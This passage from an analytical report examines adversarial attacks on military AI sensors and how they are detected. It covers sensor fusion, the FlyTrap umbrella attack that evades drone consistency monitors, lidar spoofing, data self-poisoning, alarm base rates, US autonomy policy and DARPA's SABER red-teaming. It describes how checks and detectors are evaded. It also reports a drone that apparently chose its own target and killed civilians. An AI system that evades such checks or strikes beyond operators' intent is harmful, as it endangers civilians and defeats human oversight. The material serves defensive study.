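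Computing time is less of an obstacle if the class is simple. At the 5.9% setting, Rejectron needs at most 16 rounds of training, which a centre could run overnight. A drone could then carry the finished rules and abstain whenever they disagree. For new inputs, the bounds in the example weaken to about 20% for errors and 10% for rejections. The error bound holds only if the new inputs come from the same source as the batch, so it would no longer hold once the enemy repainted its trucks.

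## Checking sensors against one another and over time

A drone approaching a single truck cannot wait for a batch of test data, but it usually has more than one sensor and a record of recent frames. A consistency check tests whether these measurements could all describe the same scene. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector instead compares an input with the training data, so it accepts a perfect copy of a familiar object. A consistency check may reject that copy because its size is wrong for its distance or it moves in an impossible way. However, the check may accept a truck in unfamiliar paint, because the measurements are still consistent with one another.

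Suppose two sensors measure the same position as z₁ and z₂, and their errors are independent, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The check calculates

r = |z₁ − z₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

and raises an alarm if r is above 1.96, which gives a 5% false alarm rate when the errors follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviations are 3 and 4 metres, the threshold is a difference of 9.8 metres. An adversary who shifts one measurement by 20 metres triggers the alarm about 98% of the time, but a shift of 5 metres triggers it only 17% of the time.

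### What can be compared

The most direct comparison is between sensors. A car in the lidar data should also appear in the camera image, in the same direction. The software can check this only if it knows exactly how the two sensors are positioned and when each one took its measurement.

A system can check sensor data over time by testing whether a target's apparent motion is plausible. A truck travelling at 60 km/h moves 1.7 metres in a tenth of a second, so a track that jumps 20 metres in that time implies a speed of 720 km/h. Slow changes, such as the drifting navigation signals described earlier, are harder to catch.

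Size and distance should also agree. In a simple camera model, an object's height in the image is

p = f × s / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, s is the object's real height and d is its distance. With an f of 2,000, a truck 3 metres high and 100 metres away is 60 pixels high. If the image is only 30 pixels high, the object is either half as tall or twice as far away. The camera alone cannot settle which, so the check needs the distance from another source.

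Checks on the raw signal can reject false data before the software forms an object. These include the pulse timing and radar speed checks described earlier. A navigation system can also compare signals from several receivers. Some drones carry several inertial sensors with different resonances, so one sound is less likely to disturb them all. Zhang, Luo and colleagues, who surveyed sensor attacks on vehicles, note that each such defence protects only one type of sensor. Users may also be unable to run these checks on lidar, because most commercial units do not give them the raw waveform.

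These checks are less useful against a good physical decoy. A full-size plywood truck with a radar reflector has the right size at the right distance, and both sensors find it in the same place. Its lack of engine heat may reveal it, but a real truck parked overnight is also cold.

### RAND's case for fusion

In the 2022 report that described the patch trials, Zhang and colleagues at RAND also considered a system that combines cameras, SAR and signals intelligence (intercepted communications). They argued that fusing the three would probably defeat adversarial attacks, because each attack at the time worked on only one kind of sensor. A printed patch, for example, does not change a radar image or a radio call. The team tested attacks on each kind of sensor separately but did not test a fused system.

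The argument assumes that fooling one sensor does not make it easier to fool the others. Even if that is true, the benefit depends on how the system combines the sensors' reports. The table shows what happens if an attack has an independent 30% chance of fooling each of three sensors.

| The system reports a target when | Chance of hiding a real target | Chance of creating a false one |
|---|---:|---:|
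| Any sensor detects it | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| At least two detect it | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| All three detect it | 65.7% | 2.7% |

If the sensors always fail together, every figure in the table becomes 30%. RAND studied only attempts to hide, which the first rule works well against. It left decoys, which exploit that rule's weakness, to later work.

A RAND case study shows that sensors can fail together without an attack. In March 2018, an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, and discarded her tracking history each time. RAND therefore recommends matching each new detection to existing tracks, whatever its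 current label.

An attacker might cause the same failure deliberately. In a demonstration on recorded driving data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's track and started a new one, which was too short for the system to predict where the car would go.

### When one sensor dominates

Fusion gives little protection if the system relies mostly on the sensor under attack. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) found that lidar-only models detect objects almost as well as models that combine lidar with cameras. Degrading the lidar data also reduces the combined models' accuracy much more than degrading the images does. This helps to explain why a camera–lidar detector in ATLAS still detected many phantom cars that did not appear in its camera images.

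The dominant sensor can also change from moment to moment. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an attack that sends false satellite signals when those signals can override a car's more reliable sensors. This can shift the car's estimated position enough to take it off the road. Many other attacks in their survey work only if the affected sensor dominates. Researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that fuses sensors, so the other results may overstate the danger to systems that use fusion well.

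Genuine measurements that arrive late can mislead a sensor-fusion system. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second, a widely used fusion model missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

### Attacks that affect several sensors

Some attacks contradict RAND's assumption more directly. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 3D-printed object from 2021 that evaded every camera–lidar fusion detector its makers tested, and a 2022 attack that falsified only lidar data but defeated all eight perception algorithms tested, including those that fused sensor data. The 2022 attack placed false points in line with a real object in the camera image. The two sensors' readings therefore matched in direction, and the camera's bounding box does not directly measure distance. A size check might have helped, because a car at half the distance should look twice as tall.

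In 2024, Zhu and colleagues went further, using objects that interfered with camera, lidar and radar at the same time. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) discuss this work in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars. Only seven covered attacks on fusion, and some of those involved manipulating a single sensor. Khan and colleagues also criticise researchers who recommend fusion as a defence without testing it against the attack they demonstrated.

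Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated a false object that appears consistently in two sensors. They inserted an image of a car or pedestrian into 400 recorded street scenes, with matching lidar points at the same place, and the system detected 85.5% of the false objects. The detector, PointPillars, is designed for lidar data, and Khan and Hasan do not report how often the false lidar points worked without the matching image, so the result cannot show how much the agreement between sensors contributed. They also inserted everything digitally, whereas a real attacker would have to align two false signals in space and within tens of milliseconds while the car moved.

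RAND's conclusion is weaker than it was in 2022, but these studies do not overturn it, because they concern sensors mounted together on one car. An object that confuses all of those sensors at short range may not fool a distant SAR and produce convincing radio traffic. However, an army could combine a dummy truck, a reflector and a radio without needing an optimised pattern.

### FlyTrap: checks that share one camera

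Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that use a camera to follow a person. In *FlyTrap*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, they used a patterned umbrella to make a drone misjudge its distance and fly closer.

Such a drone keeps its distance by keeping the box around the person at a constant size. When the person hides behind the umbrella, the tracker may draw its box around only a small part of the pattern. The drone treats the smaller box as a sign that the person has moved away, and advances until the box regains its original size. Its final distance is

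d = r × (s_u / s_p) × d₀

where d₀ is the starting distance, s_u and s_p are the sizes of the umbrella and the person, and r is the fraction of the umbrella's length that the box covers. If the umbrella and the person are the same size and r is 0.5, a drone that starts 12 metres away stops at 6. To bring it closer, r has to fall as the drone approaches. Xie and colleagues optimised some "progressive" patterns for this.

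They first tested four trackers digitally, with full knowledge of each. Their score averages success over many thresholds for box size and confidence, so it does not measure the share of drones that would be caught. Progressive patterns scored 53.6%, simpler ones 33.9%, and a printed photograph of the tracked person 36.0%. With a new person in a new place, the progressive patterns scored 34.0% and the photographs 12.6%.

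In the physical white-box trials, an experimenter carried the drone forward by hand until the box regained its original size. The starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres. Both progressive umbrellas brought the drone within half a metre every time, and none of the four simpler ones ever did. All six umbrellas always brought it within the assumed 9-metre range of a net gun, but some trials had started inside that range.

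The trials on commercial drones involved real flights and no knowledge of the tracking software. Xie and colleagues flew each drone ten times.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

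An observed rate of 60% over ten flights is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. But the DJI Mini's control screen showed the box shrinking onto part of the umbrella, so the attack seems to have worked in the intended way.

Only one umbrella succeeded against the commercial drones. Its simpler pattern, optimised against a tracker called MixFormer, resembles a standing person, so the drones may have responded to it as a smaller, more distant person. When Xie and colleagues tested patterns on trackers other than the one they were made for, the simpler patterns scored 13.1% on average. The progressive patterns, which could pull a drone closest, scored only 4.0%, so they depended more on knowing the drone's tracker.

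The team then tested three defences that check for consistency. PercepGuard examines how the shape and position of the box change over ten frames, and raises an alarm if the changes do not look like a pedestrian's. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with the output of a separate object detector and checks the person's pose over time. The table gives the alarm rates, averaged over the four trackers.

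| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person without an umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Person with an ordinary umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| FlyTrap, not adapted to the defence | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| FlyTrap, adapted to the defence | 2.8% | 52.4% |

The adapted attack almost completely evaded PercepGuard, but VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time. Xie and colleagues count this as a success because an ordinary umbrella caused even more alarms. However, a defender might accept false alarms from umbrellas in a place where people rarely carry them. The team also had to rebuild a part of VOGUES that its developers had not released.

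The third defence, VisionGuard, checks for abrupt changes in the drone's own movement. In simulation, the attack did not trigger an alarm at any threshold, though normal tracking did at some. This evidence is weaker because the team trained the defence on one normal flight and tested it on one attack and one other normal flight.

FlyTrap could satisfy these checks because almost everything they compared came from the same camera, or from movements that the camera's output caused. The attacker controlled the surface that the camera recorded, and could optimise it so that the box kept a person's proportions, matched a second detector's output, and made the apparent person recede at a believable speed, all at once. Adding these requirements reduced the attack's score by about 10 points at most, and on one tracker the score rose.

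An independent measurement of distance would be harder to fool. A printed pattern should not change the range that a radar or lidar measures to the umbrella. Even a drone with only a camera could estimate distance from its altitude and the angle at which the person appears. From a height of 5 metres, a person 12 metres away along the ground appears about 23° below the horizon, and one 5 metres away appears 45° below it. None of the three defences checks distance independently.

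### Detecting false lidar data with inertial sensors

Lidar navigation estimates a vehicle's movement by matching each lidar scan to earlier ones. False laser pulses can add points that make the match wrong, but they don't affect the vehicle's inertial sensors, which don't rely on light. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to detect attacks.

In simulation, their own attack caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for an older attack. In a physical indoor test, it succeeded nearly every time against three navigation programs, although the 100 trials for each program reused recorded sensor data with different random settings.

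The defence, ISD-SLAM, calculates the vehicle's movement a second time from inertial sensors alone, a method called dead reckoning. It then combines two disagreements:

D = w₁ × (difference in direction) + w₂ × (difference in speed)

If D crosses a threshold, the system discards the lidar position and navigates by dead reckoning. When the attack ends, it restarts lidar navigation and joins the new path to the old one.

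Nagata and colleagues chose the weights and threshold on one simulated course and tested them on others. The detector had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.97, and switching to dead reckoning prevented the sudden growth in position error. They tested the attack physically but not the defence.

Two of the three navigation programs the researchers attacked already combined lidar with inertial data. This did not prevent the errors, but comparing the two sets of measurements with each other revealed the attack. A designer who fuses sensors into one estimate should therefore also keep an independent estimate to check it against.

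The precision would probably be lower in use, because attacks would be rarer than in the test. If half of the test data came from attacks, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.97 imply a false alarm rate of about 4%. At that rate, if attacks made up only 1% of the data in use, about four in five alarms would be false.

Dead reckoning also becomes less accurate over time. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The defence therefore suits short, abrupt attacks. Nagata and colleagues did not try an attack that shifts the position slowly enough to keep D below the threshold. They also acknowledge that the weights are hard to choose for an unknown route.

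### What the attacker must now control

An attacker can pass a check against inertial data only by keeping the false movement close to the true one or by disturbing the inertial sensors as well. Sound and electromagnetic interference can disturb these sensors, but Zhang, Luo and colleagues write that both methods need close range and precise alignment. The attacker must match position, size and timing in both cameras and lidar to pass a check between them.

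The attacker also has to sustain the deception. If a false signal has an independent 90% chance of working in each frame, it has only a 35% chance of working in ten consecutive frames. That chance could be much higher if errors are correlated from frame to frame, as they probably were in RAND's patch example. The tracker also fills short gaps in detection, which helps an attacker who is creating a false object but hinders one who is hiding a real object.

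### When honest sensors disagree

Ordinary conditions can cause the same disagreements between sensors as an attack. Fog can hide a truck from a camera but not from radar. A truck may drive away between a photograph and a SAR pass, or keep its radio off, leaving signals intelligence nothing to intercept. If the designer loosens the checks to tolerate such cases, attacks that cause similar disagreements can pass too. An adversary can also create disagreements cheaply, for example by putting radar reflectors where there are no vehicles.

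With only two sensors, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong. ISD-SLAM always relies on the inertial estimate, which is reasonable for a few seconds but not for a long flight.

A better check accounts for what each sensor should be able to detect in the current conditions. Suppose radar reports a truck that has a 50% chance of being real, and the camera finds nothing. In clear weather, the camera might detect 90% of real trucks and wrongly report one in 5% of empty scenes. The chance that the truck is real then falls to about 10%. If fog reduces the camera's detection rate to 20%, the chance falls only to 46%, so the missing image is weak evidence of deception. The designer needs measured detection rates for each kind of weather, and an adversary can still use smoke to make the camera's evidence less useful.

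## What happens after an input is flagged

A flag means only that an input looks unfamiliar. The cause may be an enemy's disguise, a new model of tractor, mud on the lens or the first snow of winter. In 2026, RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* warned that the difficulty of telling an ordinary AI malfunction from a deliberate attack creates opportunities for miscalculation. The system therefore has to respond before anyone knows the cause. It can abstain, ask a person, use another sensor, or continue with caution, for example by tracking the object without firing.

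### Matching the response to the attacker's goal

Abstaining on a flagged input helps an attacker who only wants to hide. If a drone flags a striped truck and flies on, the truck survives just as it would if the drone had missed it. The flag helps the defender only if it leads to a closer look. For example, the system could record the truck's position, keep tracking it and request a radar image. A simple "abstain" rule would make the system stop looking whenever it holds fire, so designers should make these separate decisions.

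Abstaining helps most when the attacker wants the system to mistake a friendly or civilian vehicle for an enemy one, because it prevents the strike. It helps little when the attacker wants a missile launcher to pass as a bus. The system would not have fired at a bus either, so the launcher stays safe until someone checks the flagged input.

With decoys, the best response depends on the cost of each error. Holding fire at a flagged plywood truck saves a missile, but letting a doubtful drone through may cost lives. In purely financial terms, firing is worthwhile when

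(chance that the drone is armed) × (damage it would do) > (cost of the shot)

If an armed drone would do $100,000 of damage, a $2,500 interceptor that always hits is worth using when the chance that the flagged object is an armed drone exceeds 2.5%. A $500,000 missile is never worth using, because it costs more than the damage it would prevent. A cheap interceptor therefore lets the defender act on weak evidence.

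Any response to a flagged input helps an attacker who wants to waste the defender's time, because even continuing with caution slows the mission. SABER, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tests military AI against simulated attackers. In its planned exercise with driverless ground vehicles, the attackers try to reduce the vehicles' average speed (Bastian, 2025, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*). A vehicle that slows down whenever its sensor data look odd would help them do this.

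Asking a person about a flagged input takes time and a working radio link. The drones in SABER's second exercise use AI so they can finish a mission after jamming cuts them off from their operator. The designer of such a drone has to choose in advance what it will do when an input is flagged, such as break off the attack.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a system examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are disguised military trucks. Its OOD detector catches 80% of the disguised trucks and has a 5% false alarm rate. It raises

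20 × 0.80 = 16 true alarms

and

9,980 × 0.05 = 499 false alarms.

Only 16 of the 515 flagged vehicles, or about 3%, are disguised trucks. A flagged vehicle is still about 16 times as likely to be a disguised truck as one picked at random, so a flag is a good reason to look again, but it is far too weak a reason to fire.

If the enemy learned to evade the detector completely, the total number of alarms would fall only from 515 to 499, because the false alarms would continue. If false alarms are independent, their number typically varies by about 22 from one set of 10,000 vehicles to the next. The defender could not tell from the number of alarms that the detector had stopped working.

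The enemy could instead provoke false alarms by putting tarpaulins or stripes on 1,000 harmless vehicles. If the detector flags 80% of them, they cause 800 false alarms, in addition to 449 from the other 8,980 harmless vehicles.

| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No special effort against the detector | 16 | 499 | 3.1% |
| Disguised trucks evade the detector | 0 | 499 | 0% |
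| Enemy provokes alarms | 16 | 1,249 | 1.3% |

If the analysts have time for only 515 of the 1,265 alarms in the last case and choose them at random, they will see six or seven of the 16 real ones.

A second sensor can reduce the number of alarms. Suppose it checks only the 515 flagged vehicles, with the same 80% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's. About 13 disguised trucks and 25 harmless vehicles remain flagged, so about a third of the remaining alarms are real. The second sensor misses three disguised trucks that the first one flagged. It would help less if the same mud or tarpaulin confused both sensors.

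### The people who review the alarms

An operator who dismisses all 515 alarms without looking is right 97% of the time, so dismissing them can easily become a habit, and the operator may get no sign of the 16 mistakes. Carefully reviewing the 515 alarms at 30 seconds each takes 4.3 hours, or 10.5 hours with the provoked alarms included.

Careful reviewers also make mistakes. In the Pentagon figures on Maven, human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time. If reviewers judged both the disguised trucks and the harmless vehicles that were flagged with that accuracy, they would confirm 13 of the 16 trucks and wrongly confirm about 80 harmless vehicles. Only about one in seven confirmed vehicles would be a disguised truck.

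People can also defer to a machine when they have little time. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The accident shows that human approval can fail when a machine supplies the classification and a person has about a minute to question it. One accident cannot show how often people defer in this way, and the Patriot crew had no OOD detector to warn them.

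A reviewer may see very little, as a recent trial illustrates. On 15 October 2026, four driverless vehicles searched for targets at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in a demonstration of another DARPA programme. OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* reports that the vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, and that a person received each detection as a cropped image. A person had to approve every engagement, as Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* also reports.

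This arrangement protects against some mistaken strikes, but the operator never sees a target that the software missed. A cropped image may also leave out surroundings that would expose a decoy, such as ground with no tyre tracks. Neither account gives the operator's error rate or how long each decision took. Testers could measure both in the next trial, planned for December with soldiers. They could add known decoys and disguised vehicles to the images and count how many the soldiers catch, first with few false alarms and then with hundreds.

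### Learning from flagged inputs

A defender may want to add flagged inputs to the training data, as Ukraine could with striped trucks. The National Academies warn that retraining gives the enemy another chance to poison the data. A system that labels its own data can also corrupt itself even if no enemy interferes.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, July 2026) describes how this happens in detectors that update themselves without human labels. One type keeps a memory of inputs it has classified as unfamiliar and gives a higher unfamiliarity score to anything similar. It adds a fixed share of each new batch to this memory, choosing the inputs that look most unusual. If a batch contains only ordinary trucks, the detector still adds some of them. Other ordinary trucks then get higher scores, so more of them enter the memory.

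If ρ is the share of the memory that consists of ordinary inputs, the share of new additions that are also ordinary is close to

a + bρ

The memory stops changing when this equals ρ, which happens at

ρ = a / (1 − b)

Balachandran measured a and b at four levels of contamination. The last column applies the formula to them.

| Share of inputs that are truly unfamiliar | a | b | Share of memory that ends up ordinary |
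|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

The problem is worst when unfamiliar inputs are rare, because most batches then contain nothing that belongs in the memory. Disguised trucks made up only 0.2% of the vehicles in the earlier example. In tests where unfamiliar inputs came in bursts and made up no more than 10% of the data, updating lowered the detector's AUROC by an average of 0.163. When the tests were repeated with new random seeds, the drop was 0.114.

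A detector that never updates can instead raise too many false alarms. Thresholds set on training data to give a 10% false alarm rate gave 19.4% because the ordinary inputs had changed.

Balachandran's safeguard compares each candidate for the memory with a fixed reserve of ordinary examples collected beforehand, not with the memory itself, so one wrong addition cannot lead to others. In the main tests, ordinary inputs never made up more than 11.1% of the memory.

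Balachandran then simulated an attacker who makes hostile inputs resemble ordinary ones by moving each hostile input's features part of the way towards those of the nearest ordinary example in the reserve.

| Distance moved | Hostile inputs detected | False alarm rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 61.5% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 21.6% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 4.5% |

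The safeguard kept the memory clean and false alarms low, as intended, but the detector became useless against the attack. At the rates in the last row, the detector would raise about 449 false alarms among the 10,000 vehicles and probably miss all 20 disguised trucks. A defender who monitored only the false alarm rate would think the detector was working well.

The experiment used images, text and scanned documents, and the attacker changed the features directly. A real attacker would have to achieve the same effect with paint or plywood, so the figures do not predict how a weapon's sensors would perform. The memory helped little even without an attack. With the same limit on false alarms, the safeguarded detector's detection rate for unfamiliar inputs was a median of 11 percentage points lower than that of a version that ignored the memory when raising alarms.

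Balachandran also proved that some of this difficulty is unavoidable without labels. Suppose more trucks than usual start to look odd. Ordinary trucks may have changed, perhaps because of mud, or the enemy may have added trucks that resemble the oddest ordinary ones. The unlabelled data can be identical in both cases. If α is the highest acceptable false alarm rate and π is the share of hostile inputs, a detector that respects the limit in the first case can catch at most this share of hostile inputs in the second:

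α / (π + α(1 − π))

With α at 10% and π at 5%, the limit is 69%. Reliable labels remove this limit, which is a strong reason to have people confirm flagged inputs before the system learns from them. The developer should also test each updated model on a fixed set of trusted examples and keep the previous version. RAND likewise recommends recovery plans and fallback options for military AI. The National Academies suggest a monitor that checks for falling performance during use, and a test in which engineers deliberately make the model fail to see whether the monitor detects the failure.

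### What US policy requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), which took effect on 25 January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase doesn't specify how long a person needs for each decision or how many alarms one person can handle. The directive also covers enemy deception. The National Academies note that the Pentagon's operational test office must evaluate whether the weapons it oversees have met testing standards in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action".

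The first version of the directive, from 2012, listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It defined an "unintended engagement" as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that the 2023 update left the core of the policy unchanged. The 2012 definition covers a strike on a mislabelled civilian car but not a failure to strike a disguised truck. A system that abstained far too often could therefore avoid unintended engagements and still be easy to hide from.

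The 2023 directive may not last much longer. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and officials were still revising the directive late that month, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*. The 2023 version was therefore still in force, and no replacement has been confirmed since.

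US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risk that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law.

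Other policy changes could leave people less time to act on a flag. A revised US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A person would then have to notice a doubtful target and stop the system in time. The doctrine also says that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas, and the Pentagon says that a human remains in the loop for critical decisions. At UN talks in September, the United States and Russia secured the removal of a draft rule requiring a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike, according to Adevărul.

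Some weapons may already strike without that check. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that a Russian drone killed three civilians in July 2026 after operators directed it to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators believe the drone chose its own target, probably propane tanks. If it did, a flag could have prevented the strike only by making the drone abstain.

### What SABER is testing

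DARPA's *SABER* page describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as largely unknown, because researchers have usually tested attacks in conditions much more controlled than a battlefield. The programme is building a team to simulate attackers by combining physical deception, attacks on AI models, hacking and electronic warfare. Bastian, who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. SABER also covers the surroundings, sensors and data links. The Pentagon's operational test office is one of its partners.

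Bastian's plan of March 2025 allows two years. After four months of preparation, the team spends nine months attacking driverless ground vehicles and nine months attacking drones, with four experiments in each period. The last two months are for writing up the results. The plan scores the attackers with

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the weights θ sum to one. If the weights are equal and T and C are both 0.4, an attack that halves a vehicle's speed has a P of 0.5 and an R of 2.3, while one that stops the vehicle has a P of 0 and an R of 3.75. The goal is to raise R by 40% between the first and last experiments of each exercise.

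For drones, the plan divides the mission failure rate by the success rate. Taken literally, this formula would lower the attackers' score when they caused more failures. Dividing the success rate under attack by the normal success rate would avoid the problem.

No results from either exercise appear to be public. Contractors were still joining in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and in May Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests.

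SABER's exercises should provide better evidence than digital tests about whether attacks work on complete systems outdoors. But the published measures cover only speed, mission success, time and cost, not whether a system flagged the attack, how many false alarms it raised or how its operators responded.
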